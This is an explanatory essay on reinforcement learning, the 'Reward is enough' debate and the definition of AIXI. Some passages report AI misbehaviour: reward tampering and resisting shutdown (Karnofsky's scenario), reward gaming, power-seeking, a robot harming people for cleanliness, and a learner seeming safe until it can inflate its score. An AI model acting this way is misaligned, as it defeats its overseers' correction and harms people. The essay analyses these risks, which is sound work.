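# Reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence, and what AIXI shows about it

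## What a reinforcement learner is and what counts as a high-level goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The system acts, receives a reward, and over many attempts shifts toward the behaviour that earned higher rewards. In supervised learning, by contrast, a person supplies examples with the correct answers. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots and power systems. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that it has also become central to fine-tuning large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

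Some researchers see reinforcement learning as a promising route to general intelligence, while others doubt that a machine can ever get a goal like "cure this disease" from a numerical reward. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, is a reinforcement learner, so it is relevant to both views. Following the disagreement requires a few terms with fairly exact meanings.

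### The loop of action, observation and reward

For a warehouse robot that carries parcels from shelves to a packing table, the agent is the robot's control program. At each step, the program receives a camera image and a battery reading, then picks one of five actions: drive forward, turn left, turn right, lift or put down. It then receives a new image, a new battery reading and a numerical reward. The reward is +1 if a parcel has just landed on the right table, −0.2 if the robot has scraped a shelf, and 0 otherwise. The cycle then repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in general form: the agent receives a state, selects an action and gets a reward, and the environment moves to a new state.

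The environment is everything that receives the agent's actions and returns its observations and rewards. It includes the shelves, the people in the aisles, and even the robot's own wheels and camera, because the program can only send them commands and see what comes back. It also includes the scanner at the packing table that issues the +1. The path from that scanner to the program is called the reward channel.

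At each step, the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, for any history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the environment similarly, as a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept for any history and next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history.

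Many textbooks simplify the problem by assuming that the current state contains everything relevant to the future (the Markov property), so that a policy can ignore the past. This assumption fails in a warehouse where two aisles look identical on camera, because the program can only work out which one the robot is in from the record of recent turns. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about a maze, where an image of a door could come from many places, and concludes that a policy has to use the whole history or some summary of it. Work that aims at full generality tends to drop the Markov assumption. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, defines both agent and environment as mappings from histories.

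### Return and discounting

A robot that looked only at its next reward would see no reason to leave its charging point, since dozens of unrewarded steps may pass before a parcel reaches the table. Reinforcement learners therefore aim at the return, which is the total reward from a given step onward. Most formulations count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, the discounted return is

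G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose the robot can take a short route that scrapes a shelf on the second step and delivers the parcel on the third. The rewards are 0, −0.2 and 1. With γ = 0.9,

G = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.81 × 1 = −0.18 + 0.81 = 0.63

A clear route takes one step longer and brings rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so it is better. But with γ = 0.5 the scrape is better, with a return of 0.15 against 0.125 for the clear route. The warehouse and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is in effect part of the goal, and whoever sets it helps decide what the robot should do.

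Murphy gives two reasons for discounting rewards. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, and it favours agents that finish sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17 steps away. One can also read γ as a belief that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step.

The drawback of discounting is that it makes an agent short-sighted. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, calculate that with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Such an agent plans about 20 steps ahead, by the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ). Any fixed horizon is too short for some task (five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess), which is a problem for a general definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's solution is to drop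 the discount factor and consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

The same policy produces different returns on different days, because wheels slip and people step into the aisle. The goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probability. Researchers call this the value of the policy.

An agent may give up reward while it learns, and the horizon determines whether later gains make up for the loss. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and keeps to it, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. On these numbers the explorer catches up only at step 640, and with discounting its plan is better only if γ is above roughly 0.998. This is the trade-off between exploration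 and exploitation, which every reinforcement learner has to settle.

### One problem, many algorithms

"Reinforcement learning" names both a problem and the methods for attacking it. The problem is to obtain as much return as possible in an environment whose workings the learner does not initially know. Chen and colleagues similarly describe it as finding a policy that approximately maximises long-term reward without an accurate description of the environment. The problem can be stated without reference to neural networks or any particular way of updating a policy. This matters for the argument about general intelligence because if one algorithm learns too slowly or gets stuck, that is evidence about the algorithm and does not show that the problem is the wrong one to pose.

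Versions of the problem also differ in where the data come from. Chen and colleagues distinguish learning with a simulator that the learner can query about any situation, learning online from the agent's own actions as they happen, and learning offline from a fixed log of someone else's behaviour. Only the online learner faces the exploration trade-off in full. The offline learner may find nothing in its log about the actions it most needs to evaluate.

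The Two Coins Game, a toy example from Legg and Hutter, can show how two algorithms approach the same problem. In each round the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads (0, 1 or 2), then sees the coins and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The best guess depends on the coins' bias, which the player does not know in advance. With fair coins the best guess is 1, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing 2 wins 64% of rounds and guessing 1 wins only 32%.

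A model-based algorithm builds a model of its environment and plans with it. Here, it counts heads, estimates the bias, and uses the estimate to work out which guess has the best odds. A model-free algorithm keeps a running average of the reward each guess has earned, usually picks the guess with the highest average, and occasionally tries another at random. It doesn't estimate anything about the coins. Both algorithms should end up guessing 2.

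The two learners respond differently when the game changes. Suppose the house announces that a correct guess of 0 now pays 20. The head-counter can recompute (0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which beats 0.64) and switch its guess before the next toss. The other learner can't use the announcement and must keep playing until its averages change. Chen and colleagues call reusing a model in this way a notable advantage of model-based methods. Model-free methods usually need less memory and suit environments that are hard to model.

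Model-based methods also have stronger theoretical results on data efficiency. Chen and colleagues report that in environments with a finite list of states and actions, model-based algorithms reach the statistical optimum with simulated, online and offline data alike. Many classical model-free methods fall short in some regimes, including standard versions of Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken slightly toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. It is not known whether a model-free method could match the optimum in every regime and keep its memory advantage. These results concern small idealised environments, so they have little direct bearing on a neural network with billions of parameters.

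Kim and Lee describe model-free learning as the dominant approach in applied work, whereas AIXI and every other agent proven optimal in fully general environments had been model-based. They then constructed the first model-free exception, an agent that predicts its own return directly and comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run, provided that its hypotheses include the true one. The theory of ideal agents and applied work have therefore mostly dealt with different kinds of learner, which is a reason to be careful when applying conclusions from one to the other.

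### High-level goals and how to convey them

A high-level goal specifies an outcome in the world but not the steps that lead to it. "Get every order out by five o'clock" is a high-level goal, while "turn left, drive four metres, lift" is a list of steps. Some goals are higher-level than others; "cure this disease" leaves the agent much more to work out than the order deadline does. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the term underspecification for the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal provided by its operators or designers without a concrete specification of how to do it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes an ordinary computer process, which has a program, from an agent, which has a goal and generates its own course of action at runtime.

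One way to give an agent a goal is to build in a function that scores each possible outcome, so that the agent picks the actions with the highest expected score. Legg and Hutter objected that this limits each agent to one goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) is more favourable to this approach. It extends AIXI so that it can maximise a utility function over whole interaction histories instead of an external reward, partly because an agent that maximises such a reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. An agent that maximises a built-in utility function is not strictly a reinforcement learner. It also has access only to its history, not to the outcomes themselves, so a designer who wants a disease cured has to define "cured" in terms of what the agent will have observed.

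Another option is to reward the agent for achieving the goal. The agent always maximises reward, but people can vary what triggers it. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal, which in a narrow sense only works for treats but in a broader sense will learn whichever trick earns them. This approach requires a way to check that the goal has been achieved. A scanner can check that a parcel is on a table, but checking that a disease has been cured might take years of clinical trials. People may therefore be tempted to reward intermediate steps that are easier to measure, which risks rewarding the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot that earns reward for every metre driven toward the packing table, and loses nothing for driving away, can earn more by shuttling back and forth than by delivering parcels.

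One can also tell the agent in words what to do. In 2007 Legg and Hutter set this option aside because it assumed too much language ability, noting that explanation does not work well even on a dog or a cat. Language models have removed that obstacle. But an agent that understands an instruction won't necessarily follow it, and in current systems reward is a good part of what makes it do so. Chen and colleagues list instruction following among the abilities that reinforcement learning strengthens in language models. Two things can therefore go wrong separately: training may have taught the agent something other than obedience, or the instruction may not express what the speaker meant.

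In practice these methods overlap. Murphy describes goal-conditioned learning, in which the policy takes the goal as an extra input and the reward is 1 if the agent reaches that goal and 0 otherwise. The goal can even be a sentence, with a second model scoring how closely a camera image matches it. The user then states the goal in words, but the agent still learns from a numerical reward. Anyone who claims that a reward cannot convey a high-level goal needs to specify which of these arrangements they mean.

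### A working definition of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They drew this wording from features that recurred across dozens of earlier definitions, which they gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). By this definition, a chess program that cannot learn draughts has little general intelligence, however well it plays chess. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the formal version as a reference point, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. For everyday use, they define human-level general intelligence as roughly the median person's ability on most cognitive tasks.

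Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews six families of definition, from IQ scores to learning efficiency, finds none widely agreed, and argues for one based on prediction and the ability to benefit from it. The choice of definition matters here because Legg and Hutter's formal measure scores agents by the reward they collect, which makes a perfect reinforcement learner maximally intelligent more or less by definition. The measure doesn't settle how to build an intelligent agent, since one that learned mainly by imitation could score well and one trained entirely on reward could score badly.

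Whether reinforcement learning is a good route to general intelligence depends on whether training on reward can produce agents that succeed at many goals in many environments, and whether people can direct such an agent toward a high-level goal they choose.

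## The arguments for and against reinforcement learning as a route

The fullest case for reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence is "Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind. Silver had worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that reached superhuman strength at Go and other board games, and Sutton is a founder of the field. Several critics replied under titles such as "Reward is not enough". Some years before the paper, Richard Loosemore had made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning could never control an intelligent system as a whole.

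### The case that reward is enough

Silver and his co-authors define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they use reward to measure success. Most of their argument rests on one step, which Samuel Alexander quotes in full in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*. If an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its cumulative reward, then any ability that its environment repeatedly requires must eventually appear in that behaviour. The human world repeatedly requires perception, language and social skills, so a good enough learner in a rich enough world should acquire them all without a separate objective for each.

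Their example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn much reward, the robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, and remember where they are. It also has to follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade small children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) quotes this example in *Reward is not enough* in order to attack it.

"Reward is enough" claims that getting maximal reward in a rich world would require many abilities, which is close to a truism. It also conjectures that a learner people can actually build would find those abilities. Alexander points out that the paper argues for six abilities (knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation) and then generalises to all the rest. Six examples don't establish the general claim, just as Newtonian physics passed many experiments before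 it failed some. He proposes testing the claim on the ability to design reinforcement learners. Humans have this ability, so if no reward could teach it, reward would not be enough.

Sutton defended the paper in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Hanson complained that the paper said little about how an agent builds an internal model of the world. Sutton replied that it was about the problem, not methods for solving it. He argued that an agent needs a model to get reward, so reward is enough to drive the agent to create one. He pointed to AlphaZero, which started with only winning and losing as its goal and arrived at subtle notions of safety and control of the board.

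Hanson also doubted that one number could stand for everything a person wants. Sutton answered that someone who wants both an expensive car and a nice home, and can't afford both, does trade one against the other, which suggests a common scale. He said it had taken him many years to become comfortable with this view. He now treated it as a null hypothesis, to keep for as long as he could, which is a milder commitment than the paper's title suggests.

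### Reward or imitation

Large language models first learn by predicting the next word of human text, and they have become far more general than any game-playing program. In the 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton why this was not the better route. Sutton's main reason was that a model trained to imitate people learns what a person would say, but nothing in that training defines the right thing to say. With a reward, the right action is the one that brings more reward, and an agent can check anything people have told it against that standard. Sutton also argued that predicting text is not a goal in his sense, because it does not change the world.

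Sutton also argued from how animals learn. Nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its eyes or tongue, so it has to try things and see what happens. Patel objected that human culture depends on imitation, because no one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a thin layer on top of trial and error.

Patel's stronger objection was that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. Imitation trains a model until some of its answers are right, and reward can then improve it. A model trained this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that finding a proof is closer to computation than to learning how the physical world behaves. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that researchers who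 start there have always become locked into that approach. Patel's argument is stronger, because a pattern in past research is a weak reason to reject a combination that works.

Sutton's more recent position is compatible with the combination. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about the two men's company, Oak Lab, Javed had no objection to any amount of training on human data. They object that a language model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stop changing once people start to use it. They rely on what they call the big world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge can only be a rough approximation, which it must keep revising for the part of the world it is in.

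For the same reason, they reject synthetic data as a substitute for experience. Javed argued that a drone could learn to navigate by echoes from its own flights, whereas creating a synthetic data set would require an expert who already understood the task. The interviewer countered that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against real roads. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposed alternative, a model-based reinforcement learner in which every component keeps learning.

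Silver has committed himself more fully. He and Sutton repeated the call for learning from experience in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), and Fortune (2026) described him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who saw it as the only way for AI to surpass human knowledge. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The investment shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea is right.

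### Loosemore's case against global control

Loosemore wrote *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* in response to warnings about dangerous AI. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had described a future reinforcement learner that alters its reward sensor to report the maximum and then resists shutdown. Loosemore argued that nobody could build a reinforcement learner clever enough to do this, so the threat was a fiction.

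He distinguished local from global control. Reinforcement learning works locally, in small circuits where the reward is clear and the possible policies are short and few, and he believed the human brain contains such circuits. Under global control, reward would govern the whole system's choices. He argued that a usable reward signal is then almost impossible to find, a single plan may run for years, and the number of possible plans becomes enormous.

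Loosemore's main evidence was the failure of behaviourism, a school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour through stimuli, responses and rewards. In its standard experiment, a rat presses a lever by chance and receives food, which strengthens the connection between the two without any planning by the rat. Loosemore objected that a graduate who gets a good job after years of study cannot have learned to study this way, because the reward comes years later and the graduate has never experienced it before. He also denied that a student facing an equation picks the right method because it was once rewarded among quintillions of random actions, such as singing on the table.

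Behaviourists responded by adding machinery, such as a memory of past actions that the animal could scan and reinforce later. In Loosemore's account, psychologists had concluded by the 1960s that the extra machinery explained the behaviour by itself, and they dropped reinforcement from the explanation. He saw AI following the same course. DeepMind's Atari player already contained mechanisms besides reinforcement learning, and the tasks in a 2008 reinforcement learning competition, such as keeping a simulated helicopter steady, needed no more than an insect's intelligence.

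He then forecast how much computing power larger tasks would need:

| Task for a reinforcement learner | Computing power, according to Loosemore |
|---|---|
| Balancing a stick | A hobbyist's circuit board |
| Flying a model helicopter | A PC |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Living like a rat in the real world | More than all the computers on Earth |
| Cooking a meal | All the computing power in the local galactic cluster |
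| Matching Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe, made into a computer |

Only the first three rows describe things that reinforcement learners had done. The others extend a curve for which he gave no calculation, though the number of possible plans does grow exponentially with their length. A warehouse robot with five actions has about 9.8 million possible sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty, so a learner that had to try whole plans one at a time would be hopeless.

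Commenters replied that no one proposes such a learner. Kaj Sotala, citing the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, distinguished the reinforcement learning problem from any one algorithm for solving it, and argued that a reinforcement learner need not act at random or without understanding. Another commenter said that in the simplest version, the agent predicts the reward each action will lead to, by whatever method, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

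Loosemore answered that this was the extra machinery again. A system clever enough for real situations has thousands of interacting parts, and he saw no reason why the final choice should depend on one number. That last step, he thought, would throw away the subtlety of everything before it. In practice, he said, reinforcement learning stops working when the other parts become clever.

Sotala was right, and the failure of behaviourism counts only against the rat-and-lever mechanism. Loosemore's rejoinder amounts to a separate claim, that reward contributes little to any system that works. Researchers can test this by comparing a system before and after it is trained on reward. One commenter in the thread suggested that human intelligence combines large-scale learning without rewards with a crude reinforcement learner that uses the results. Developers of language models have since built something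 similar, and their systems have reached a gold-medal standard in mathematics on existing computers, which fits badly with Loosemore's curve. He could still reply that the systems gained most of their ability from imitation, or that proving theorems is easier for a machine than cooking.

### Replies to "Reward is enough"

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the argument circular because it measures intelligence by reward and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compared it to the explanation given by Molière's doctor that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the conjecture isn't circular, since a trained agent could fail to develop language.

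Roitblat also disputed the evidence from AlphaZero. Its designers had supplied the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and a network that assigns a probability to each move from a given board position. The program did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. In his view, reward only selects among actions that already exist, which is why a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly like a bat. Reward therefore cannot teach a system to formulate problems for itself, which he thought general intelligence requires.

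The point about AlphaZero is sound, and it limits what we can conclude from success at board games. The point about selection is weaker, because a small set of actions can produce an unlimited number of sequences. For example, an agent that can only type letters can still write a new program.

Glukhov made a related distinction between improvement and invention. He argued that trial and error might discover that sending a message several times reduces errors, but could never arrive at block codes, which protect a message with far less extra data by attaching a short mathematical summary. "Inventions are human creations", he wrote. In the same year DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a reinforcement learner, found ways to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps than any known method, so Glukhov was wrong about where the limit of trial and error lies.

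Glukhov's objection to the kitchen robot example is better. A robot that maximises cleanliness might get rid of every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. It can't learn by trial and error that killing is wrong, so someone has to build in that constraint beforehand and check it again when the family gets a new pet or has another child. Glukhov admits that designers could put such constraints into the reward, but he argues that human intelligence would then be supplying part of what the paper credits to reward.

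In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes argued that a single reward signal should not train every part of a mind. He imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain changes after each bad experience to make it less likely to happen again. On a camping trip, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. Afterwards he is less inclined to go camping, as intended, but he is also less inclined to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. Perception has to learn from what is there, whether or not it is welcome. The model-based player in the Two Coins Game already separates learning what is there from learning what is rewarding.

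Byrnes then asks which process the paper describes. If reward acts only as an outer loop that shapes the learner, as evolution shaped brains, the claim is trivially true, since humans exist. If the claim is that the running mind is one reward-driven algorithm, he thinks it is false. He expects a general intelligence to run a reinforcement learning algorithm alongside other parts that learn by prediction. Sutton also wants agents to build models, so he and Byrnes disagree about little beyond what to call the whole system.

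### Four claims within the dismissal

The case against using reinforcement learning to give a machine a goal like "cure this disease" combines four claims: that reward is too sparse to teach long tasks, that a number cannot express the goal, that people can only train a goal into the agent and cannot tell it the goal, and that the learner will pursue the reward signal instead of the goal. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and they do not all support each other. For example, a learner must be capable to cheat its way to reward, but Loosemore thought a capable reinforcement learner was impossible.

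**Reward is too sparse to teach long tasks.** Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this argument in an October 2025 interview, comparing reinforcement learning to sucking supervision through a straw. A model may write a long solution to a mathematics problem and be graded only on the final answer. That one grade makes every step more or less likely, so a correct answer reinforces any wrong turns along the way. He added that the earlier methods were worse.

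In the AIhub conversation, Sutton's answer to late rewards was the value function, a learned prediction of future reward. A chess player gets no reward until the game ends but has a sense of doing better or worse throughout, and can learn from each change in that sense. In the warehouse, the first delivery raises the robot's estimate for the last position before the table. The next time the robot reaches that position, it raises its estimate for the position before that one. Credit moves back toward the start in this way, so the robot never has to connect its first turn directly with the delivery.

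This doesn't help a robot that has never delivered a parcel. If only one sequence of ten steps succeeds and the robot chooses at random among five actions at each step, its chance of success is about one in 9.8 million. If imitation has taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time, its chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about one in nine. Patel's point about combining the two methods rests on this difference.

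The claim would gain support if the number of attempts kept growing exponentially with the length of the task, even for learners with value functions and a good start, or if success always depended on people rewarding the intermediate steps. It would lose support if learners mastered long tasks from a single reward at the end in a moderate number of attempts. Experimenters would need to test the model before training it on reward, to see how much it could already do from imitation.

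**A number cannot express the goal.** Theorists can settle part of this claim by defining a class of goals and proving whether a reward exists for each. They have found some goals that no Markov reward captures, and Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reject the reliance on a single number. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a goal that people can state and judge, but for which every reward ranks some worse behaviour above a better one. A general method for turning goals that people can state and judge into rewards would refute it. Glukhov's example of a murderous robot provides neither, since it shows only that cleanliness alone was the wrong reward.

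One objection to reinforcement learning is that people can give an agent a goal only by training it in. A rat learns about a lever by pressing it, and a machine that learned this way would have to cure many diseases before it could aim at curing one. Goal-conditioned learning could avoid this problem by making the goal an input. An agent that pursued a new goal described in words, without further reward, would be evidence against the objection. If agents could do this only for goals similar to those in training, the objection would largely stand. An agent that adopts a new goal but lacks the skill to achieve it does not support the objection.

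One argument against reinforcement learning is that the learner will pursue the reward signal instead of the intended goal. Loosemore thought that only a crude reinforcement learner would tamper with its sensors. On this view, a teenager might redefine "trash" as whatever is in the bedroom wastebasket to get out of a chore, but anyone sensible eventually sees that this habit ends badly. A commenter replied that any system with preferences can end up gaming its own measure of success. Theorists have since worked out conditions under which an ideal learner would tamper.

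Alexander notes that developers often release only the trained policy, which no longer receives any reward. Such a policy has no reward signal to take control of, but it may keep habits that earned high reward in training. Researchers therefore need to study agents both during and after training.

The claim would gain support if agents that understood the intended task still chose a higher-scoring route that their designers would reject, especially if more capable agents did so more often. Capable agents that know how to inflate their score and have the opportunity, but don't do it, would be evidence against it. Good behaviour from a weak agent is little evidence either way because, as Karnofsky warned, a learner may look safe in testing until it knows enough about the world to work out how to inflate its score.

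## How AIXI is defined and what has been proved about it

In 2000, Marcus Hutter first defined AIXI, which is, on paper, the kind of highly capable reinforcement learner that Loosemore argued nobody could build. It combines a standard planning method with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it takes every possible program into account, but its definition is precise enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about what it would do.

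### Prediction by weighing every program

Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 010101 and must give odds for the next one. "Alternate forever" fits the data, but so does "alternate for six bits, then print only ones", and so do infinitely many other rules. Solomonoff induction keeps all of them. It treats each rule as a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and gives more weight to shorter programs. The weight of a string x is

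ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. This is also the probability that the machine prints x first if someone feeds it coin flips, since coin flips produce any given ten-bit program one time in 1,024. To get the odds that the next bit is 0, the predictor divides ξ(0101010) by ξ(010101). Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents the method as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest.

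The method makes few mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. If the shortest program for the sequence is 1,000 bits long (the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, K), that program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and keeps it, because it never predicts wrongly. The total weight of all programs starts at no more than 1. Whenever the predictor assigns the wrong bit the higher probability, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that fail to print the right bit, and these programs drop out. The total can halve at most 1,000 times before it reaches the weight of the correct program, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence.

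Sequences that involve chance have a similar guarantee. If a program can compute the true odds, the predictor's odds converge to them. Hutter bounds the total expected squared error at about 0.35 × K, where K is now the complexity of the true odds. Because this total is finite over infinitely many steps, the error must shrink toward zero.

These guarantees depend only slightly on the choice of universal machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. A program that takes 1,000 bits in one language may take 1,300 in another, but the difference cannot exceed the length of a program that translates between them. A bad choice of language therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes for the predictor, but there is no such limit for AIXI.

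### From predicting to acting

An agent's actions can change the data it receives, unlike a predictor's guesses, so Hutter makes each hypothesis a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The program has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so percepts can't depend on actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Giving each program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), as before, produces a mixture of all computable environments.

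AIXI learns by updating these weights. It discards any program that prints a percept different from the one it receives, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. If a hypothesis only assigns probabilities to percepts, Bayes' rule multiplies its old weight by the probability it gave to the percept and divides by the probability that the whole mixture gave. In the Two Coins Game, suppose "both coins are fair" and "both land heads 80% of the time" start with equal weight. Two heads have a probability of 0.25 under the first hypothesis and 0.64 under the second, so if both coins land heads on the first toss, the weights become about 0.28 and 0.72.

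Planning uses the same mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line. At step k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces after each operator show what it ranges over. The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
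- a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward, and the subscript gives the step.
- U is the universal machine, q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ means that q, given these actions, prints exactly these percepts.
- max picks the best value over the possible actions, and arg max gives the action that achieves it.
- Σ adds up over the possible percepts, or, at the end, over the programs.

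The formula is easiest to read from the right. For any complete history, the last sum gives the total weight of the programs that would produce it. Since the percepts up to step k − 1 have already happened, only programs that fit the past contribute. The square brackets contain the reward still to come in that history. The alternating operators work backward from the end of the agent's lifetime, averaging over percepts, which the agent doesn't control, and maximising over the actions it can choose. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. Other versions of AIXI replace the fixed lifetime with discounting.

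### Reward as something to find out

AIXI has to infer what earns reward, because the equation doesn't specify it. The reward arrives as part of the percept, and each program q has to predict it along with the observation. Inferring what earns reward is therefore part of the same problem as inferring how the world behaves.

In the warehouse, one program might give a reward of +1 for a parcel on the right table, while another gives +1 for a parcel on any table. Until a parcel lands on a wrong table, both programs fit the history, and their relative weights depend only on their lengths. AIXI takes both into account when it plans, and it may be worth delivering one parcel to the wrong table to find out which is correct. Hutter put the reward outside the agent because people will be part of its environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. Wyeth and Hutter note that rewards supplied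 from outside the agent could encode almost any task.

AIXI also learns from its observations, even when the reward is 0. After a thousand unrewarded steps, an AIXI robot would know the layout of the aisles and how its wheels respond. When the first parcel earned a reward, the robot could immediately plan a route to the next one. Karpathy's image of supervision through a straw therefore fits a learner that improves only from its final reward, but not AIXI.

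Hutter describes a class of environments in which one action out of a large number always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, with no other clue. If the correct action is a 20-bit code, there are about a million candidates, and any agent may have to try nearly all of them. A predictor facing a sequence of similar complexity would make only around 20 mistakes, because it sees the right answer after every guess. In general, a predictor's mistakes grow in proportion to the complexity K, while an agent's can grow like 2^K. Agents can do much better when their observations contain information about the environment, so the difficulty of learning from a sparse reward depends largely on what else the agent can see.

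### Exploration as a result of planning

Many practical learners explore because they are programmed to take a random action now and then. AIXI has no such rule, but it will sometimes give up immediate reward to learn something.

Suppose only two hypotheses remain, A and B, and the program for B is two bits longer than the program for A. B then has a quarter of A's weight, so the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The agent can go left or right. Going left always gives a reward of 0.5, while going right gives 0 if A is true and 1 if B is true.

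On the next step alone, going right has an expected reward of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for going left. But trying right once reveals which hypothesis is true. If it is B, the agent keeps going right and earns 1 per step. If it is A, the agent goes back to left, having lost 0.5. Over five steps, trying right first has an expected total reward of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (0 + 4 × 0.5) = 2.6, while always going left gives 2.5.

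| Steps left | Always go left | Try right first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

AIXI would therefore go left with three steps remaining, try right with five, and do either with four. It explores because its plan includes what it would do after each possible result, not because the equation contains a bonus for curiosity.

The example also shows how exploration can fail. If B has weight w, trying right loses an expected 0.5 − w of reward on the first step and gains an expected 0.5w on each later step, so it breaks even after 1/w − 2 further steps. That is 3 steps for w = 0.2, 18 for w = 0.05 and 998 for w = 0.001. With an endless life and a discount factor of 0.9, all later steps together count as much as nine immediate ones, and AIXI tries right only if w is above 1/11, or about 9%. If B starts at 5%, AIXI goes left forever, because going left gives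 a reward of 0.5 under both hypotheses and so never produces evidence that could change the weights. If B is true, AIXI gets half the reward it could have had, even though every decision was the best one given its starting weights.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence rests on the same mixture. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

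where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the environment and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected return in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments count for more, but each one counts for something. *Universal Intelligence* derives the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had already introduced with AIXI.

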